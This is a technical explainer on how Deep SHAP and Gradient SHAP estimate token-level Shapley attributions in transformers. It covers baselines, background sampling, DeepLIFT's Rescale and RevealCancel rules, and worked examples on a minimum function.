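# Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP for token importance in deep networks and transformers

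## Token importance and the exact Shapley value

Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP estimate how much each piece of an input text contributed to a neural network's output. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, a framework introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both methods approximate the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Computing it exactly for a network takes a number of model runs that doubles with each added piece of text, and the two methods are designed to avoid this computation. The formula alone does not fully specify the exact value for a network, so that value must be defined before we can judge how close the estimates come.

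### Attributing an output to tokens

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens because the tokenizer splits "Krusty" and "Krab" in two. The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In this example, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, which is a probability of about 36%.

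An attribution method divides one such number among the eight input tokens. Each token gets a signed score, positive if its presence raised the log-probability of "No" and negative if it lowered it. The user chooses which number to explain. For a language model this is usually the log-probability of a chosen next token, and for a classifier it is the score or probability of a class. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the class probability. Explaining a whole reply requires a separate attribution for each of its tokens, so a six-token answer to the eight-token question yields 48 scores. The choice of output can change the ranking. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explained the same tree model in log-odds and in probabilities, and the important features came out in a different order because the conversion between the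 two scales is not linear.

A score also needs a baseline, an input that represents absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include one in their definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because people who blame a cause implicitly compare with a situation where that cause is absent. For text, they suggest replacing the token's vector with a vector of zeros. A padding token or a mask token can also serve as the baseline, and the scores depend on which option the user chooses.

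*SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates word scores with a sentiment classifier and the sentence "Sorry! I wish that went better". The model's average output is 0.5 and its output for this sentence is 0.29. The word scores must account for the difference, so they sum to −0.21.

### How a transformer turns tokens into an output

Most current language models are transformers, the architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each token enters as an integer, its number in the vocabulary, and a learned table maps that integer to a vector called the embedding, which had 512 coordinates in the original model. The original model also added a vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. Some later models instead use rotary embeddings, which multiply quantities inside the attention layers according to the relative position of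 two tokens (*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, 2023).

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, learned linear maps turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how strongly the first should draw on the second. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, converts these products into attention weights, and the output at each position is the weighted sum of the values:

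$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Several such heads run side by side. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. In the original transformer it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (the function $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$), and multiplies by a second matrix, going from 512 coordinates up to 2,048 and back.

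A residual connection adds the input of each attention or feed-forward part to its output. In the decoder models of *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), a layer's output is therefore its input plus the attention output plus the feed-forward output. Layer normalisation rescales a vector using the mean and spread of its own coordinates. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) describes encoders that normalise after every attention and feed-forward part, but other transformers place the normalisation elsewhere. After the last layer, a linear map produces one number per vocabulary token, called the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

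Token effects in a transformer do not simply add up, because attention multiplies input-dependent weights by input-dependent values, and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on every coordinate of the vector. For example, the word "not" may have little effect in one sentence and reverse the sentiment of another, depending on what follows it. A method that scores single tokens therefore needs a rule for dividing the effects that several tokens produce together.

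### The game and the formula

The Shapley value supplies such a rule once there is a game to apply it to. The players are the $n$ tokens of the input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, where each $x_i$ is an embedding. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the tokens. Its payoff $v(S)$ is the network's output when the tokens in $S$ keep their real embeddings and all others take those of the baseline $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{\bar S}).$$

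*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley, and *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies it to language models that process financial text. Absent tokens keep their places in the sequence. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* mentions deleting them instead, but deletion shortens the text and shifts the positions of the remaining tokens, so it defines a different game.

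Adding token $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes the payoff by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the token's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions without $i$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The weight has a simple meaning. Suppose the tokens arrive one at a time in a random order. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, since there are $|S|!$ ways to order those before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order those after, out of $n!$ orders in all. So the Shapley value is the token's average effect on the output at the moment of its arrival.

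A function of two numbers is enough to see this at work, and small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The right-hand form shows that a very small ReLU network can compute this function. Suppose the input is $(2,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and each number is a token with a one-coordinate embedding. The output is $\min(0,0)=0$ with neither token present, $\min(2,0)=0$ with only the first, $\min(0,1)=0$ with only the second, and $\min(2,1)=1$ with both. Adding the second token in either order therefore increases the output by 1. Each token is added second in half of the orders, so each has an exact Shapley value of 1/2.

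### What the axioms guarantee

The case for using this formula rests on a uniqueness theorem. Mosca and colleagues list four properties. The scores add up to the total payoff, here the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Two tokens that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. A token that never makes a difference gets zero. If the payoff is the sum of two games, each token's score is the sum of its scores in the two. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) notes that the first property has many names, including efficiency, summation to delta and conservation; it is called completeness from here on. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from three properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together: completeness, which they call local accuracy; a score of zero for missing features; and consistency.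 Consistency means that if a model changes so that a token's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its score must not fall.

The theorem picks out one way to divide the payoffs of a given game $v$, but it doesn't determine how to get $v$ from a network, which limits what it implies about language models. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published methods that all use the Shapley formula but give very different scores because they define a feature's absence differently. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer any one of these methods.

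The formula itself is also open to some doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same minimum function with the input $(1,3)$ and a zero baseline. The Shapley value again splits the credit evenly, while their own method, Integrated Gradients, gives all of it to the smaller number because only that number limits the result. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". An "exact" Shapley value is thus exact for a stated game. It can be used to test methods that claim to approximate it, but it is not necessarily the only sensible account of which inputs mattered.

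### The cost, and two ways to sample

Computing all the scores with the formula requires the payoff of every coalition, and $n$ tokens have $2^n$ coalitions. The eight-token question takes only 256 model runs, but twenty tokens take 1,048,576, and a hundred take about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put the practical limit at one or two dozen features.

Beyond that limit, general-purpose estimators sample. Permutation sampling draws a random order of the tokens, starts from the baseline, switches the tokens on one after another, and records each change in the output. One order costs $n+1$ runs and yields one marginal contribution for every token; the estimate is the average over many orders. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, treats the problem as a regression. It fits a linear function of token presence to the outputs of many coalitions, giving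 a coalition $S$ the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values if every coalition takes part. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions: with eight tokens, a coalition of one weighs twenty times as much as a coalition of four. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared such estimators on tree models, for which exact values are cheap to get. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that spend more samples on the features with noisier contributions did better. Neither permutation sampling nor Kernel SHAP needs to look inside the network, and a long enough run of either can stand in for the exact value on longer texts, at the price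 of some sampling error. Even a rough explanation of a single output token takes at least a couple of hundred model calls, by the estimate in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

### Several baselines instead of one

A single baseline has an obvious blind spot. A token whose embedding happens to equal the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever its role in the text, since switching it on changes nothing. A common remedy is to use a background sample, a set of baselines $b^1,\dots,b^K$, and to define the payoff of a coalition as the average output over all of them:

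$$v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S;\,b^k_{\bar S}).$$

The Shapley value for this game is the average of the Shapley values for the $K$ single baselines, because the payoff is an average of $K$ single-baseline payoffs and the Shapley formula is linear in the payoff. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove the result by exchanging the sum over orders with the sum over baselines. Completeness still holds, with the scores summing to the output at the input minus the average output over the background sample. The calculation takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as it does for a single baseline.

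Averaging the baselines first and explaining the output against the mean input removes this factor, and it gives the right answer if the model is linear, because the average can then move inside $f$. Lundberg and Lee derive this shortcut by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, and the original Deep SHAP used a mean baseline for this reason. Chen, Lundberg and Lee object that networks are not linear, so the averaging has to come last.

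The minimum function shows how much the two can differ. The input is still $(2,1)$, and the background sample is $\{(0,0),(2,0)\}$, whose mean is $(1,0)$.

| Tokens present | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (2,0) | Mean baseline (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | min(0,0) = 0 | min(2,0) = 0 | min(1,0) = 0 |
| first only | min(2,0) = 0 | min(2,0) = 0 | min(2,0) = 0 |
| second only | min(0,1) = 0 | min(2,1) = 1 | min(1,1) = 1 |
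| both | min(2,1) = 1 | min(2,1) = 1 | min(2,1) = 1 |
| Shapley value of the first | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the second | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Against $(2,0)$ the first token equals its baseline and gets 0. Averaging the two single-baseline columns gives the exact values for the background sample, 0.25 for the first token and 0.75 for the second. The mean baseline gives 0 and 1 instead. At the mean, the first number is 1, which is already too high to limit the minimum, so raising it to 2 has no effect. Averaging the baselines removes the case where the first number starts at 0 and does limit the minimum.

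Another problem with text is that the average of several token embeddings is generally not the embedding of any token. Chen, Covert and colleagues make the same point about discrete features in general.

### Conditioning on the tokens kept

The background sample fills the empty places without regard to the tokens that stay. Lundberg and Lee's formal definition of SHAP values was different. It sets the payoff to the expected output given the kept tokens,

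$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

so that the replacements have to be plausible beside them. If a coalition keeps "San" from "San Francisco", the conditional version will often fill the next place with "Francisco" again, and "San" earns credit for much of what "Francisco" does. A background sample would put in whatever its members have at that position.

Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, in which the model computes $y^2$ and never uses $x$. Nearly all the data consist of the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in equal shares, so the average output is 2.5. The input to be explained is a very rare point, $(5,5)$, with an output of 25. Learning that $x=5$ identifies this point just as well as learning that $y=5$, so each feature gets half of the difference between 25 and 2.5,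 which is 11.25. The baseline method gives $x$ zero for every choice of baseline. Conditional Shapley values also credited unused features on real data. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten variables had no influence on the prediction but still got nonzero scores.

Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. Jullum and colleagues use the conditional version and argue that ignoring dependence between features can lead to inconsistent explanations. The baseline game also runs the network on mixtures of real text and filler that may be unlike anything in its training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs produce artefacts in the scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues think the two versions describe different things. Conditional values describe which features carry information about the output, including through their correlations with other features,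 while unconditional values describe how the model uses its inputs.

For language models, the conditional version is also hard to estimate because it needs a distribution over the missing tokens for every coalition. Searching a corpus for matching examples soon fails, since few texts match a given one in more than a handful of places, so another model has to be trained to fill in the missing tokens or predict the conditional expectation. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP use baselines instead, so their scores should be compared with the exact Shapley values for the same baseline or background sample. If the scores differ from conditional Shapley values, the cause may be the change of game rather than approximation error.

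### Whole tokens or embedding coordinates

The last choice is what to treat as a player. A network represents each token as a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP both compute a score for each coordinate. The token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use the same sum for groups of features, and it preserves completeness as long as the groups do not overlap and together cover every feature.

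The sum of a token's coordinate Shapley values need not equal its Shapley value in a game where whole tokens are the players. Suppose token A has two coordinates, $a_1$ and $a_2$, token B has one coordinate, $b_1$, and the output is $\min(a_1,a_2,b_1)$. All coordinates are 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three are present. If the coordinates are the players, each gets 1/3, so A's total is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. If the tokens are the players, both are necessary and each gets 1/2. A's share is larger in the first game only because A has two coordinates and B has one.

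*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces the difference to interactions that cross group boundaries. When the players are single features, an interaction among $k$ of them is split into $k$ equal shares, and each group gets one share for each of its features involved. When the players are groups, each group involved gets one equal share. The two methods agree for an interaction between one coordinate of A and one of B, but can differ when three or more coordinates are involved. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations coincide if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. With a fixed baseline, the first condition is enough. A transformer does not meet that condition because attention mixes the tokens.

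Whole tokens seem the more natural players. A coalition of coordinates can combine half of a word's embedding with half of the baseline's, which gives a vector that belongs to no token. Enumeration is also feasible only with whole tokens. The eight-token question has 256 coalitions of tokens, but with 512 coordinates per token it has $2^{4096}$ coalitions of coordinates. An experiment that enumerates coalitions to get exact values for a transformer therefore has to use whole tokens, and the gap it measures between those values and a fast method's includes any difference caused by switching from coordinates to tokens as players.

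## How Deep SHAP computes token scores

Deep SHAP uses a network's internal values, which Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling do not use, and needs one backward pass per baseline. The backward pass comes from an earlier method, DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures). Deep SHAP reinterprets the quantities computed in this pass as Shapley values of small parts of the network.

### DeepLIFT and its multipliers

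Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set out to explain the output at the input minus the output at a baseline. They run the network on both and record the value of every unit, meaning every single number that the network computes along the way. A unit with value $t$ at the input and $t^0$ at the baseline has changed by $\Delta t=t-t^0$. DeepLIFT divides this change among the units $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that feed into $t$. Each gets a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}$, and together they satisfy

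$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t.$$

This is completeness, applied to every unit in the network as well as to the final output.

Differences from a baseline carry information that gradients miss, since a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change at the input. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network with two inputs whose output levels off once their sum exceeds 1. At the input $(1,1)$, both gradients are zero, even though the output differs from that at the baseline $(0,0)$. They also consider the function $\text{ReLU}(x-10)$. As $x$ passes 10, the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to just over 10, and the constant term gets an offsetting −10. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives $x$ the function's output, which grows from 0 without a jump.

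The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

It resembles a partial derivative, but one measured over the whole distance from the baseline. Multipliers also combine across layers in the way derivatives do. If inputs $x_i$ feed into hidden units $y_j$, and these feed into an output $z$, then

$$m_{\Delta x_i\Delta z}=\sum_j m_{\Delta y_j\Delta z}\,m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}.$$

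The sum covers every path from $x_i$ to $z$. This chain rule is a definition, unlike the chain rule for derivatives, which is a theorem. Shrikumar and colleagues justify it by proving that it preserves completeness, but exact Shapley values do not obey it in general. A program can apply the rule from the output back to the inputs in a single pass, as it does for gradients.

### Linear, Rescale and RevealCancel

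The chain rule requires a multiplier for every step in the network. If a unit computes $h=c+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the contribution of each input is $w_i\Delta x_i$ and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The constant $c$ cancels in the difference, so it receives no attribution.

A nonlinear function of one number, $y=g(h)$, has only one input, which must account for the whole change in the output. The Rescale rule follows directly:

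$$m_{\Delta h\Delta y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}=\frac{g(h)-g(h^0)}{h-h^0}.$$

When $h$ is very close to its baseline value the division becomes unstable, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative there.

Rescale gives all the terms that make up $h$ the same multiplier, even if some pushed $h$ up and others pulled it down. The RevealCancel rule separates the two. It adds the positive terms $w_i\Delta x_i$ into $\Delta h^+$ and the negative ones into $\Delta h^-$, and then treats these sums as two players who can arrive in either order:

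$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^0+\Delta h^+)-g(h^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^0+\Delta h^-+\Delta h^+)-g(h^0+\Delta h^-)\bigr],$$

$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^0+\Delta h^-)-g(h^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^0+\Delta h^++\Delta h^-)-g(h^0+\Delta h^+)\bigr].$$

$\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the exact Shapley values of a two-player game. The positive terms share the multiplier $\Delta y^+/\Delta h^+$, and the negative terms share $\Delta y^-/\Delta h^-$.

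The minimum function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which Shrikumar and colleagues use to motivate RevealCancel, shows the difference. Its exact Shapley values at the input $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline are 1/2 and 1/2. The network computes $h=x_1-x_2$, $r=\text{ReLU}(h)$, and the output $x_1-r$. Both $h$ and $r$ are 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

With Rescale, the ReLU has a multiplier of $1/1=1$. The first number reaches the output along two paths. The direct path has a multiplier of 1 and the path through the ReLU has a multiplier of −1, so they cancel and the first number scores 0. The second, smaller number enters $h$ with a weight of −1, and $r$ enters the output with a weight of −1, so the second number has a multiplier of 1 and gets the full score of 1.

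With RevealCancel, $\Delta h^+=2$ comes from the first number and $\Delta h^-=-1$ from the second. The formulas give

$$\Delta r^+=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac32,\qquad \Delta r^-=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=-\tfrac12.$$

The first number contributes 2 directly and $-3/2$ through the ReLU, for a total of 1/2. The second contributes $-(-1/2)=1/2$. Both scores match the exact Shapley values because the ReLU here has one positive and one negative term, so the two players in the rule are the two inputs. When several inputs have terms of the same sign, RevealCancel groups them and divides the group's credit in proportion to their terms, so their scores may not match their Shapley values.

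RevealCancel is not always better than Rescale. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences, in which they had planted short patterns that two proteins bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences with both patterns, which is close to a minimum function. With Rescale in every layer, the scores occasionally failed to show that one of the patterns mattered for this task. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier. They think this is probably because a convolutional unit that stays inactive may have received only noise. Rescale gives that unit's inputs scores of zero, while RevealCancel can still credit the positive terms for the effect they would have had alone.

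### Shapley values of small components

Lundberg and Lee observed that DeepLIFT's scores already satisfy two of their three properties, completeness and giving zero to missing features. Only the Shapley value satisfies both of these and the third, consistency. Lundberg and Lee also noted that DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinear components were heuristic choices. Their method, Deep SHAP, derives each component's rule from that component's own Shapley values.

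Take a network with two inner components, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which read the inputs $x$ and produce $u_1$ and $u_2$. An outer component $f_3$ turns these into the output. Deep SHAP first computes the Shapley values of each component separately and divides them by the change in the corresponding input:

$$m_{u_jf_3}=\frac{\phi_j(f_3,u)}{u_j-\mathbb{E}[u_j]},\qquad m_{x_if_j}=\frac{\phi_i(f_j,x)}{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]}.$$

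It then applies DeepLIFT's chain rule and converts the result back into a score:

$$m_{x_if_3}=\sum_{j=1}^{2}m_{x_if_j}\,m_{u_jf_3},\qquad \phi_i(f_3,x)\approx m_{x_if_3}\,(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]).$$

The expectations are means over the data and serve as the baseline. The Shapley values for each component can be exact, but Deep SHAP combines them approximately. It treats each component as if it were linear between its baseline and actual values, with the multiplier as the slope.

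Lundberg and Lee list three kinds of component with Shapley values that are easy to compute. For a linear function, the Shapley value of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. For an activation function with one input, that input gets credit for the whole change in output, which is the Rescale rule. The third kind is the maximum of several numbers, as in max pooling, a common step in image networks. Shrikumar and colleagues had nothing better for this case than the gradient, which gives all the credit to the largest number. Lundberg and Lee sort the inputs and calculate the probability that each one raises the maximum when the inputs arrive in random order. For $M$ inputs, this takes time proportional to $M^2$, compared with $M2^M$ for the general formula.

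For a network made only of linear layers and one-input activations, this construction yields exactly the Linear and Rescale rules, so only the baseline and the interpretation are new. In their 2022 journal article, Chen and colleagues similarly interpret Deep SHAP as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and an average baseline, though they find the original description too brief and informal to show exactly how the two methods differ. The equations also don't specify whether the denominators use the mean of a hidden value over the data or the hidden value that the network computes for the mean input, and these generally differ.

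The scores also depend on how the network is divided into components. In the minimum example, Rescale is exact for the ReLU and for the subtraction inside it when each is treated separately, but the combined scores are 0 and 1. Treating them as a single component with two players would give 1/2 and 1/2. Chen and colleagues describe a family of such rules, the "k-partition approximation", which splits a unit's inputs into $K$ sets, computes the exact Shapley value of each set, and distributes it linearly among the members. Rescale has $K=1$ and RevealCancel has $K=2$. A larger $K$ comes closer to the unit's true Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with $K$. A unit in the feed-forward part of the original transformer has 512 inputs, so computing exact values for even one such unit is infeasible.

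Attention is also difficult because softmax, products of two varying quantities and normalisation each take several inputs, and none is linear or a maximum. Software therefore needs separate rules for these operations.

### From one mean baseline to many baselines

The 2017 version of Deep SHAP compares the input with a single mean baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, call this a problem and fix it by running the backward pass separately for each member of a background sample and averaging the scores. They justify this with the averaging result for Shapley values described earlier.

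Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged DeepLIFT scores over shuffled copies of each DNA sequence, as a practical measure. Chen and colleagues gave a reason for averaging and stated what the average is meant to estimate.

They illustrate the effect with a network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. When the only baseline is an all-black image, dark pixels get very little credit, even when they make up the object. The dark parts of a plane, a horse and an ostrich get substantial credit when 1,000 random training images are used as baselines instead. The comparison is mostly visual and covers few images.

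Averaging over baselines affects what the scores measure as well as their quality. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex accounted for much of the score when he was compared with the general population, but when he was compared with other older men, sex no longer contributed and age contributed less.

Using more baselines does not correct the errors that the propagation rule makes for each baseline. The minimum function with the background sample $\{(0,0),(2,0)\}$ is an example. Each cell gives the score of the first number and then the second, for the input $(2,1)$.

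| Scores | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (2,0) | Average of the two | Mean baseline (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| RevealCancel | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 and 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 and 1 |

After averaging, RevealCancel gives the right answer for the background sample. Rescale still gives 0 and 1 because it is already wrong for the baseline $(0,0)$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error in general terms, describing the method as a biased but faster way to estimate the Shapley value. A larger background sample reduces the noise from sampling baselines but does not remove the bias.

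The method's name has changed along with its definition. The 2019 workshop paper and the 2021 preprint of the journal article both call the many-baseline method DeepSHAP. The 2022 article calls it G-DeepSHAP, for "generalized", and uses DeepSHAP only for the mean-baseline version. The documentation of the SHAP software library, which Lundberg started, calls the many-baseline version Deep SHAP. It describes the method as an enhanced DeepLIFT whose scores sum to the current output minus the average output over the background sample, but it does not list the rule used for each kind of layer. From here on, "Deep SHAP" means the many-baseline version.

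Studies that use Deep SHAP generally follow this definition too. For instance, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* averages DeepLIFT scores over 50 random reference samples.

### The generalised rescale rule

Chen and colleagues extend the Rescale idea from layers to whole models that feed into one another, such as a neural network whose outputs go into a decision-tree model. Each model in the chain can use any attribution method that satisfies completeness for that model. They use DeepLIFT for networks, exact Shapley values for linear models, and a fast exact algorithm for trees.

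Consider one stage with inputs $l$ and outputs $j$. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in output $j$ between the baseline and the input, and let $A_{lj}$ be the part of that change that the stage's own attribution method assigns to input $l$. The later stages have already given output $j$ a score $s_j$. The generalised rescale rule passes the scores back as

$$s'_l=\sum_j A_{lj}\,\frac{s_j}{\Delta_j}.$$

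The fraction $s_j/\Delta_j$ is a multiplier, and for a single activation function the formula reduces to the ordinary Rescale rule.

The proof of completeness takes two lines. Adding up the new scores and exchanging the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_l s'_l=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{\Delta_j}\sum_l A_{lj}=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{\Delta_j}\,\Delta_j=\sum_j s_j,$$

where the middle step uses completeness within the stage. The total therefore stays the same at every step back through the chain. At the last stage it equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so the scores of the original inputs add up to that difference as well. Averaging over a background sample then gives the output minus the average baseline output. If every stage is linear, the rule gives the exact Shapley values too.

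When an output has not changed, $\Delta_j$ is zero, and Chen and colleagues set the fraction to zero. This keeps the total the same as long as the later stages give unchanged values a score of zero, which Shapley values do. But it can move credit between inputs. In the minimum network with the mean baseline $(1,0)$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ is 1 both at the baseline and at the input. If we set the multiplier of the unchanged ReLU to zero, the first number gets a score of 1 through the direct path and the second gets 0. If we use the derivative, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, the scores are 0 and 1, which is correct. Both pairs add up to 1, so both would pass a completeness check.

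Chen and colleagues tested the generalised rule on a neural network that extracts features from handwritten digits and passes them to a tree model. The rule was about ten times faster than the model-agnostic methods, each of which used 100,000 samples, according to their 2021 preprint. They then replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest positive or negative scores with average values and measured how much the prediction changed. The rule did better than Kernel SHAP on this test and about as well as IME, a sampling estimator of Shapley values.

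### From embeddings to token scores

For a text of $n$ tokens and a background sample of $K$ baselines, the whole calculation runs as follows.

1. Choose one output number to explain, and switch off any random behaviour that the network uses only in training, such as dropout.
2. Convert the text into its embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Prepare $K$ baselines $b^1,\dots,b^K$, each with $n$ embeddings, so that every token has a counterpart at the same position.
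3. Run the network on the input and on one baseline, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
4. Give the chosen output a multiplier of 1. Move backwards through the network and multiply by the weight at each linear step, by the ratio of changes at each one-input nonlinearity, and by the multiplier from its own rule at every other operation. Where several paths meet, add their multipliers.
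5. At the embeddings, multiply the multiplier of each coordinate by that coordinate's difference from the baseline.
6. Add up the results for all coordinates of a token to get its score for this baseline.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other baselines and average the token scores.

In one formula, with $c$ running over the coordinates of token $i$ and $m^{(k)}_{ic}$ for the multiplier against baseline $k$, the score is

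$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_c m^{(k)}_{ic}\,\bigl(x_{ic}-b^k_{ic}\bigr).$$

Deep SHAP starts its calculation at the embeddings because token IDs are only labels, and the difference between two IDs is meaningless. In PyTorch models, the SHAP library can return scores for the input to a chosen layer, so the user can pick the first layer after the embedding table. Models that add position vectors to the embeddings add the same vector to the input and the baseline at each position, so it cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the input.

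For step 1, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the logit, the number that goes into the final softmax or sigmoid, rather than the probability that comes out. Suppose a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, takes $x_1+x_2$ as its input, with a zero baseline. At $(50,0)$ the output has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first input gets a score of 0.5. At $(100,100)$ the output is again almost 1, and each input gets only 0.25, although the first is now twice as large. Scores for the logit would be 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 and 100 in the second. A single logit does not reflect competition between classes, so Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest subtracting each input's average contribution across all classes. For a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary.

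Step 2 allows more choices for text than for images. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes several options for explaining a transformer classifier with Integrated Gradients. The baseline keeps the real embeddings of the padding tokens and of the markers that open and close the text, so these tokens get a score of zero. It replaces the other embeddings with zeros, mask-token embeddings, padding-token embeddings or the mean input embedding. These baselines also work for Deep SHAP. The scores then reflect only the effect of the words, because the padding and markers stay fixed.

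Deep SHAP needs one forward pass and one backward pass for each baseline, plus a single forward pass for the input, which all baselines can share. A background sample of 100 therefore takes about 200 passes for any number of tokens, though each pass takes longer on a longer text. Enumerating every coalition of a twenty-token text against the same 100 baselines would take about 105 million forward passes. The advantage is smaller for very short texts. The eight-token question from earlier has 256 coalitions, so exact values for a single baseline take about as much computation as Deep SHAP with 100 baselines.

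According to the SHAP documentation, 100 background samples give a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 give a very good one, because the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 background samples gave consistent attributions in their experiments. Explaining another output token requires another backward pass for each background sample, because the multipliers apply to only one output.

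Researchers also apply Deep SHAP to deeper layers. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) includes a layer version among six attribution methods for transformer language models. This version treats the activations inside a chosen layer as the features, so the scores belong to internal units. By the proof above, they still add up to the change in the output, but the attention layers below have already mixed information from different tokens, so a score at one position no longer belongs to one token.

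### The evidence from 2017

Lundberg and Lee supported their framework with two studies of human judgement and a test on images. In the studies, they asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to assign credit for the output of simple models. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with one given by a person who understands it.

In one study, 30 participants divided a patient's sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 if the patient had only one of the two symptoms, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Participants divided the score of 2. Each symptom adds 5 to the score if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.

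The other study gave 52 participants a story about three men who earned money according to the best score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earned 5 dollars. With a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The first two men split the first 4 dollars because either could have earned that amount alone, and the first man gets the fifth dollar because only he scored 5. A gradient rule for the maximum would give him all 5 dollars.

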